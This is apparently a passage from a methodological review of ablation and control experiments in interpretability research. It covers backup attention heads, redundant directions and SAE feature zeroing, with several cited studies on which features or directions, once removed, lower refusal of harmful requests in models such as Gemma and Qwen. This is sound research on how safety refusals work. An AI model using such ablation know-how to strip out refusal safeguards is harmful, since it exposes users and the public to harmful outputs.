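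The test case was GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Removing the circuit's three main heads only lowered the model's preference for that name from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately did in total.

The method ranked most of the eight backups near the top of its 141 candidates, but it also ranked some wrong candidates highly. Its average precision, which is higher when fewer wrong candidates rank above correct ones, was 0.56. A random ranking would score about 0.06.

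The study includes a good null control for the choice of starting set. The researchers took 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, in the damage caused by removing them and in the resulting change in the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the main heads did not reveal the backups. The probability that a true backup ranked above another head fell from 0.94 to 0.40, slightly below chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

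Some self-repair involves no backup. The model rescales its activations to a standard length, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger. When the researchers fixed this scaling at its original values, the known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects. The researchers also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response accounted for much of the repair.

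The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In 12 tests covering four types of head, the growth score had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measure of repair. None of the tests concerned refusal. The method also needs a starting set of heads, which Kwon's search didn't produce. A refusal study could start with the heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction, or with heads that earlier studies linked to safety.

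### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on. They argue that later components already respond to the main one in the intact model, and that ablation only reveals this response. They write a later component's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose described earlier, which runs from 1 at the main component's normal value to −1 at its value on the opposite kind of prompt, and "own" is the part of the later component's contribution that doesn't depend on the dose. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight. With own = 1 and γ = −2, it contributes −1 at λ = 1, 1 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = −1.

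Comparing only the intact model with full removal can't show whether an effect switches on abruptly or grows in proportion to the amount removed, because both patterns fit two points. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses in four chat models and used them to predict the effects at doses in between, with R² values of 0.65 to 0.91. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. Most of this evidence comes from true-or-false questions, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether it applies to longer replies.

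On either account, ablating the main component alone understates its importance. But a component that opposes refusal in the intact model is easier to find than a dormant backup, because ablating the opposing component should make refusal more likely. A search like Kwon's would still miss it without a continuous score, because a refusal rate that starts at 100% can't rise.

### Directions have backups too

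Removing one direction can leave a copy of the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation h = (y, y), which stores y twice. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, y). A classifier that read the first coordinate now fails, but a newly fitted one can read y from the second. If the model uses the second coordinate too, its behaviour doesn't change, even though it may depend entirely on y.

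Jiang removed directions from Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two small models trained to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Removing any single fitted direction had little effect on this task. Jiang then removed 256 directions, fitting each new one to whatever information remained. The two models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% after removing 256 random directions. The results varied widely between training runs, but it was clearly wrong to conclude from removing one direction that the models didn't rely on this information.

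One run of a smaller Mamba model gave a more convincing null. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new classifier barely beat chance, but the model still solved the task perfectly well. In that run, at least, the model did not need the information in any form that a linear classifier could read at that layer.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removes refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The paper infers that an edit confined to a few directions can't change refusal in this model. The single-direction result doesn't establish this, because several directions may each carry enough of the signal to preserve refusal when the others are removed.

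### A control from the opposite label

Alam's study shows how to build a positive control when no component is known to matter. It audits a method for finding attention heads that cause social bias. The study prompted Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to choose which of two social groups was, for example, more trustworthy. It scored a response as unfair if it chose a group and fair if it declined or hedged.

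The method scores every head separately on unfair and fair replies. Its prescribed heads are those in the top 20 for unfair replies but not in the top 20 for fair ones, which gave ten heads per model. Zeroing them should make the model fairer. Alam also reversed the rule to get a complement set of ten heads that rank highly for fair replies but not for unfair ones. On 80 new questions, the replies changed as follows:

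| Model | Heads zeroed | Fair to unfair | Unfair to fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Prescribed | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen | Complement | 8 | 0 |
| Llama | Prescribed | 11 | 3 |
| Llama | Complement | 13 | 0 |

Zeroing the complement sets changed 21 replies from fair to unfair (8 for Qwen and 13 for Llama) and none the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the two-sided p-values would be 0.008 for Qwen and 0.0002 for Llama. The complement heads went through the same scoring, code, questions and labels as the prescribed ones, so a broken hook or an insensitive test can't explain why zeroing the prescribed heads failed to reduce unfairness.

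The control mainly shows that the test can detect a drop in refusals, but the method was supposed to increase them. Some random sets from the same layers did increase refusals, though, so the test could detect increases too.

Alam declines to claim that the complement heads are a refusal mechanism: "We claim the control, not the mechanism." This caution is right because random sets from the same layers produced unfairness rates from 64% to 100% in Qwen, and the complement set fell inside that range. A positive control only has to produce a detectable effect, but a claim about these heads specifically would require them to have a larger effect than the random sets.

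The contrast between the two sets is also less stable than the 21 flips suggest. When Alam selected Qwen's heads using another reading of the method's formula, zeroing the prescribed heads changed eight replies from fair to unfair and none the other way. Whichever reading Alam used, zeroing the prescribed heads did not reduce unfairness in any usable test. The one apparent reduction from prescribed heads, in Llama, came from an ablation that left 31% of replies unclassifiable, and Alam excluded it.

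### What a credible null result includes

A study that reports no effect should show that the ablation acted on each component it tested. Kwon's check of the scores and Alam's check before every run both do this, and they take little work. If the study ablates a direction, an equivalent check is to fit a new classifier afterward and see whether the information is gone.

The study also needs a known effect that the same test detects. For Kwon's search, the obvious choice is to ablate the refusal direction in the same model and score the replies the same way. The known effect should be about as subtle as the one under investigation, a requirement that SteerCheck's change of output language did not meet. The test must also detect the known effect at the site being studied. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used a positive control that removed directions chosen for their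 influence on a particular word. The test detected 79% and 100% of these ablations at two layers of Pythia-160M, but only 55% and 7% at two layers of Pythia-410M. At the worst layer, 93% of the ablations harmed the chosen word less than they harmed other words, so a null result there would not be evidence that an effect is absent.

Even when a positive control passes, the test may not have enough data. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a physiological analysis in which all the controls passed, but 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual. Kwon's test on a 14-billion-parameter model used 16 prompts. If removing a layer's attention stopped 17% of refusals, a 16-prompt test would still show no change about one time in 20.

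Finally, researchers should ablate components jointly, because a working hook and a sensitive measure won't reveal a backup component that becomes active only when others are ablated. Ablating more heads does more general damage, so they should compare each joint ablation with ablations of random sets of the same size from the same layers, and read the replies to check for that damage. If the model still refuses, they can conclude that none of the sets they tested was necessary for refusal on those prompts. The model may still have a refusal circuit, because the search may have left out the right combination.

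## Zeroing the features of another kind of refusal

Chat models refuse to help with crimes, and they often refuse to reveal the instructions their developers gave them. Researchers can use one kind of refusal as a control for the other. If they think a set of SAE features matters for refusing harmful requests, they can zero the features tied to refusing to reveal instructions and check that the model still refuses harmful requests. This is off-target-family zeroing, where a family is the set of features that a selection procedure ties to one behaviour.

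The full design has two families, A and B, and two behaviours, a and b. Researchers zero each family in turn and measure both behaviours each time. If e(A, a) is the fall in behaviour a after zeroing family A, the design gives two contrasts:

contrast for a = e(A, a) − e(B, a)

contrast for b = e(B, b) − e(A, b)

If each family matters mainly for its own behaviour, both contrasts are positive. General damage can't produce that pattern, because if zeroing A did more damage overall, it would disrupt both behaviours more than zeroing B would, and the contrast for b would be negative. This check wasn't possible in Huang's comparison of copying with addition, which had two tasks but only one selected set of heads.

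A random set of features is a weaker control than an off-target family because most SAE features are inactive on any given token, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. The SAE in the experiment below has about 16,000 features, of which about 91 are active at a time, so 250 random features would include only one or two active ones on average. The features in an off-target family are active on some prompts and carry information about them. They also come from the same search as the target family, so the search itself gives the target family no advantage.

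However, an off-target family can be inactive on the prompts being tested. For example, features that respond to questions about the model may not activate on a request for help with a crime. Zeroing them on that request would then be no harder a test than zeroing random features. To rule this out, a study should report how far each ablation moved the activations on each kind of prompt.

### Harmful requests and questions about the model

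Khindkar and Povarova used this design on Gemma-2-9B-IT in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026). They wrote harmful requests, self-reference prompts (questions about the model's own instructions and rules) and ordinary factual questions. They chose features using 10 prompts of each kind and tested them on another 10 to 20.

At layer 20 of 42, they ranked the features by how much more active each feature was on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, and took the top 250. They chose 250 self-reference features the same way. To ablate a family, they encoded the activation with the SAE, set that family's 250 features to zero and put the decoded result back into the model.

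| Features zeroed | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of self-reference prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content family | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference family | 95% | 35% |

The contrast is 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points for harmful prompts and 65 − 0 = 65 percentage points for self-reference prompts. The model answered all the ordinary questions in every condition.

Zeroing random features left refusals unchanged. This is a weak null for the reason given above, but it does rule out SAE reconstruction error as an explanation for the other results. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so every ablation introduced some error, and the random ablation introduced similar error without reducing refusals.

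The samples are small. All the percentages are multiples of five, which fits 20 prompts per category. With 20 prompts, the 55% could reflect a true rate from about 32% to 77%, and the 35% could reflect one from 15% to 59%. Even when none of 20 refusals are lost, the true loss rate could be as high as 14%.

Even so, chance differences between prompts are unlikely to explain the contrasts. Zeroing the harmful-content family stopped 9 of 20 harmful-prompt refusals, and zeroing the self-reference family stopped 1. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.008 or 0.02, depending on whether that one prompt was also among the nine. For self-reference prompts, the counts are 13 and 0, and p is about 0.0002. These p-values apply to new prompts of the same kinds. They don't show how often two other families would produce the same pattern, because the experiment tested only one pair.

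Both kinds of refusal started at 100%. That ceiling could hide leakage between the families, but it couldn't create two positive contrasts.

### The second contrast nearly disappears

The refusal rates came from a classifier that looks for phrases typical of refusals. Khindkar and Povarova also had GPT-4o-mini score each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it complied with the request. The table gives the average change in that score, with 95% intervals.

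| Features zeroed | Harmful prompts | Self-reference prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content family | +0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) | +0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) |
| Self-reference family | +0.05 (0.00 to 0.15) | +0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55) |

On this measure, the contrast is 0.80 for harmful prompts and 0.15 for self-reference prompts. Zeroing the self-reference family made the model use fewer refusal phrases but did not clearly make it more likely to answer.

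The judge also sorted the replies into formal refusals, deflections and neither. Before the ablation, 65% of replies to self-reference prompts were formal refusals and 35% were deflections. Afterwards, 40% were formal refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither. So the model still refused or deflected 90% of the time, although the phrase classifier measured a refusal rate of 35%. The gap was smaller for harmful prompts, where the classifier counted 45% of replies as no longer refusing and the judge counted 25%.

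Other ablations have also changed the wording of refusals more than their substance. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) ablated 50 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B and classified its replies to 520 harmful requests. Most often, the model stopped saying it was unable to help and instead said the activity was illegal or unethical. These replies were still refusals, but a search for first-person phrases could have missed them.

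A separate steering experiment supports the idea that Gemma's features affect wording. Khindkar and Povarova added the difference-in-means direction for harmful prompts while the model read self-reference prompts. At the highest strength, words and phrases about harm and safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now refused as if the questions were dangerous. The word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase may come from more formulaic refusals.

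In a repeat of the ablations at layer 31, zeroing the harmful-content family raised the compliance score on self-reference prompts by 0.65, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.35. The score can therefore rise on these prompts even though a model with no hidden instructions has nothing to reveal, which makes the small effect of zeroing the self-reference family more informative.

The off-target control also failed at layer 31, where the harmful-content family had almost as large an effect on self-reference prompts (0.65) as on harmful ones (0.75). The self-reference family raised the score on its own prompts by only 0.20, so the contrast for those prompts was 0.20 − 0.65 = −0.45. At layer 9, the harmful-content family had almost no effect even on harmful prompts. So the evidence that each family mainly affects its own kind of refusal comes only from layer 20, and on the compliance score it holds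 only for the harmful-content family.

### When two kinds of refusal share features

Zeroing the features of another kind of refusal works best as a control if the two kinds of refusal depend on separate features. Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 5. On harmful prompts, features specific to harm contribute 4 and a shared core of refusal features contributes another 4. On self-reference prompts, a different set of specific features and the same shared core contribute 4 each.

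| Features zeroed | Harmful prompts: score | Refuses? | Self-reference prompts: score | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| Harm-specific | 4 | No | 8 | Yes |
| Harm-specific and shared | 0 | No | 4 | No |

A search for features more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones will select both the harm-specific features and the shared core. Zeroing that family stops both kinds of refusal, so the control fails even though half of the family's contribution is specific to harm. The difference is still visible in the scores, which fall by 8 on harmful prompts and by 4 on prompts that draw the other kind of refusal. If the model instead refused whenever the score exceeded 3, the same family would pass on refusal counts despite containing the shared core.

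Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a core in the same Gemma model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they compared 11 sets of prompts that models refuse or should decline for different reasons, such as harm, missing information or a task the model can't do. A small group of SAE features recurred across the sets, and many others appeared in only one or a few.

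Their ablations suggest that different kinds of refusal partly share a mechanism. Across three models, ablating a direction fitted to safety refusals left in place 30 to 50% of the refusals in categories such as incomplete or unsupported requests. Ablating a direction fitted to a mixture of all 11 sets reduced refusals much more broadly.

Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma at a high strength made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. A two-by-two test based on steering at that strength would have found almost no contrast between the families, even though ablation did find differences. The similar refusal rates make sense if each direction can trigger the same final response.

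Khindkar and Povarova consider whether their results come from two separate circuits or from two detectors that feed one shared mechanism for refusing. They favour separate circuits because the families' effects changed differently across layers. But the leakage at layer 31 seems to fit a shared mechanism at least as well. If the two detectors are separate at layer 20 and their outputs merge later, each ablation at layer 20 would affect only one kind of refusal, while later ablations could affect both. The top harmful-content features at layer 31 also suggest a shared mechanism, since they responded to apologies and safety warnings.

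A study can test for a shared core by dividing the selected features into three groups: those in only the first family, those in only the second, and those in both. Zeroing either of the first two groups should mainly affect its own kind of refusal, and zeroing the third should affect both. If the third group is empty, the two kinds of refusal may still share something in later layers.

### Random features are often silent

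Many feature studies have no natural second family, so they compare the selected features with random ones. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) zeroed 14 random SAE features in a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had no chat training and answered most harmful requests. The share of harmful replies was 90.3% before and 90.4% after.

This result was almost guaranteed. Each layer's SAE had 20,480 features, of which about 128 were active on a typical token, so a random feature was active about 0.6% of the time. Ablating 14 such features would have removed nothing on roughly nine tokens in ten. Ding and colleagues' own method increased some features and zeroed others, so the random condition also differed in the type of edit.

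Ablating larger random sets can damage a model's other abilities with little effect on refusal. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports an example from Gemma-2-9B. Ablating 1,600 random features produced coherent harmful answers to only 1.5% of requests that the model had originally refused, compared with 22% for 1,600 features aligned with the refusal direction. But the random ablation cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 70% to 38%, while ablating the selected features lowered it only to 66%. The damage from the random ablation was barely visible on MMLU, where accuracy fell by about one point.

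The random set was a fairly demanding null in that experiment because it disrupted the model's reasoning and still left most refusals in place. The same number of random features was a much weaker null in Gemma-2-27B, where ablating them changed the activations by 2% of their length, compared with 27.5% for the selected features. Matching two ablations by number of features is therefore a poor method.

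### Matching the length of the ablation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for matching ablations by size in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same features when it writes out its reasoning before answering as when it answers directly. They ran each question both ways, found the SAE features active at the answer in both runs, removed those features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

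For a norm-matched control, they took features that were active only in the direct run and added them to a set in random order. After each addition, they decoded the set into a vector and measured its length. They stopped when

| ‖v_R‖ − ‖v_S‖ | ≤ τ‖v_S‖

where v_S is the vector that the shared features contribute to the activation, v_R is the vector from the random set and τ is a tolerance.

The decoding step matters because features can reinforce or cancel each other, so neither the number of features nor their total activation gives the size of the edit. For example, if two features contribute vectors of length 3 and 4, their sum has length 7 if they point the same way, 5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

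On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the average falls in answer probability were:

| Model | Shared features | Norm-matched features | Share of effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.11 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.14 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 43% |

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of their controls as approximately zero. That description is reasonable for the Gemma models but not for Llama, where the matched features reproduced more than 40% of the effect.

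The small pool of control features is also a problem. In Llama, the shared features made up about 61% of all features active in either run. The features outside the overlap were only about 63% as numerous as the shared ones, so a typical control set could not contain as many active features as the shared set. The features active only in the direct run were fewer still and may sometimes have been too weak to reach the target length. A study that uses this procedure should report how often the matching succeeded and the lengths it achieved.

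Ablating the same number of the most active features, whether shared or not, had about the same effect as ablating the shared ones. In Qwen3-8B, the falls were 0.68 and 0.67. The shared features may matter because they are the strongest, not because both runs use them. Length matching doesn't settle this, since many weak features can add up to the same length as a few strong ones. KL matching would equalize the disturbance to unrelated outputs, but it wouldn't settle the question either.

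Wang and colleagues also tested sufficiency, by setting the activation to zero and restoring only the shared features. In Llama, this recovered 102% of the original answer probability on LogiQA, while restoring the same number of random features recovered 92%. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 115% and 8%. Without the random condition, the results from the two models would have seemed equally good evidence that the shared features were sufficient.

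### Matching how active the features are

Researchers can also compare each selected feature with others that fire about as often and as strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this for features that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. In one test, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When 20 control sets matched on frequency and average strength were ablated instead, accuracy averaged 93.6%, with a spread of 4 points.

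The study compared the target with its controls using a t-test, which tests whether the average control differs from the target, not how often a control does as much damage as the target. With enough draws, even a target well inside the range of the controls could get a tiny p-value, so the 75-point gap is better evidence here.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used five controls for each feature linked to a single token, matched to the feature only on activation strength. Ablating the controls almost never changed that token's rank among the model's predictions. So strong activation alone isn't enough to affect the token's rank, but the controls may have affected other tokens.

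Active features can also serve as controls for steering. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering a model against a group of three features produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. The controls were unrelated groups of three features that were active on the relevant prompts and whose combined vector had nearly the same length as the original group's. None of the four control groups with published results produced placeholder text. Steering with one of them garbled 54% of outputs, compared with 4% for the original group, so general damage was not enough to produce the placeholders. The positive result is small, though, and four of the seven cases came from a single prompt.

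### A null can reject chance without confirming a label

Researchers often name an SAE feature after the text on which it is most active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an October 2026 test of such labels in two small Pythia models, at two layers each. The researchers labelled each feature with the next token that became most over-represented when the feature was active:

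enrichment = P(token | feature active) / P(token)

They accepted a label if its enrichment exceeded 4, and checked this rule on four null features at each layer: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with added noise, and a feature that was almost never active. The rule rejected all 16, none of which had an enrichment above 1.2.

That perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because enrichment can't exceed 1/P(feature active). A feature active on half of all tokens can score at most 2. The researchers counted the first three kinds of null as active whenever the activation had a positive component along the direction, which could easily happen on a quarter or more of the tokens. If it did, those 12 nulls could not have passed. The real features could be active only when they were among the 32 strongest on a token, so their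 maximum possible enrichment was much higher. The researchers call the set of nulls limited. Under an earlier definition of the label, one noisy copy did pass, with an enrichment of 69.

They then tested the accepted labels by ablation. If a feature really helps the model predict its label token C, removing it should harm predictions of C more than other predictions. They measured this with

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE

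where ΔL is the increase in prediction loss and SE is the standard error of the difference. A label counted as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss on C rose.

Of the 600 most enriched features, 405 had enough test data and suitable controls. Each had three matched controls from the same layer, with similar activity but different labels. Ablation supported 45% of the selected features and 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 29 to 58 percentage points, so the labels carry information about what the features do. But more than half of the selected features failed the ablation test, even though the labelling rule had rejected every null.

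The 0.5% is low partly because the researchers counted a set of three controls as supported only if a majority passed. Using only the first control for each feature gives 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance from a cutoff of 1.96. The gap between the selected features and the controls is large with either figure. An earlier run, with one control per feature matched only on how often it was active, gave 46% for the selected features and 7% for the controls. The researchers revised several parts of the analysis after seeing that run, but the main result hardly changed.

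A label that fails the ablation test may still be correct. The positive controls described earlier showed that the test was unreliable in the larger Pythia model. In the smaller one, it detected 90% of known effects and supported 40% of the labels, so missed effects probably explain only some of the failures. A second test, which activated features where they were normally silent, supported 65% of the labels. At least one of the two tests supported 70%. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of its successes may not be specific to the labelled features.

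A label can pass a statistical test and still describe a feature poorly. The researchers could not test 118 features labelled with the token "send" because it never appeared in the text used for the ablation test. In the text used for labelling, it appeared 140 times, always as part of the name "Townsend" and always in the same article. Those features may respond to the name, the article's subject or something about its style. Any of these would produce a high enrichment score, so the score rules out a chance association with the token but doesn't show which explanation is right.

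The Gemma families have the same ambiguity. Of the 15 features ranked highest for harmful content at layer 20, only 3 had descriptions directly about harm, while 4 concerned related subjects such as biology, programming and security, and 4 concerned forms of discourse. At layer 9, the top features included step-by-step guides and do-it-yourself projects. The harmful prompts mostly asked for instructions, while the ordinary ones asked for facts, so the procedure could have selected features for practical instructions as well as features for harm.

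Harmless requests for instructions on the same subjects could separate these explanations, which neither random features nor the self-reference family can do. The researchers could choose another 250 features by comparing those requests with factual questions, then zero them. If the original family is correctly labeled "harmful content", the model should still refuse harmful prompts. If refusals fell from 100% to about 55% again, that label would be wrong, even though the family passed both earlier controls.
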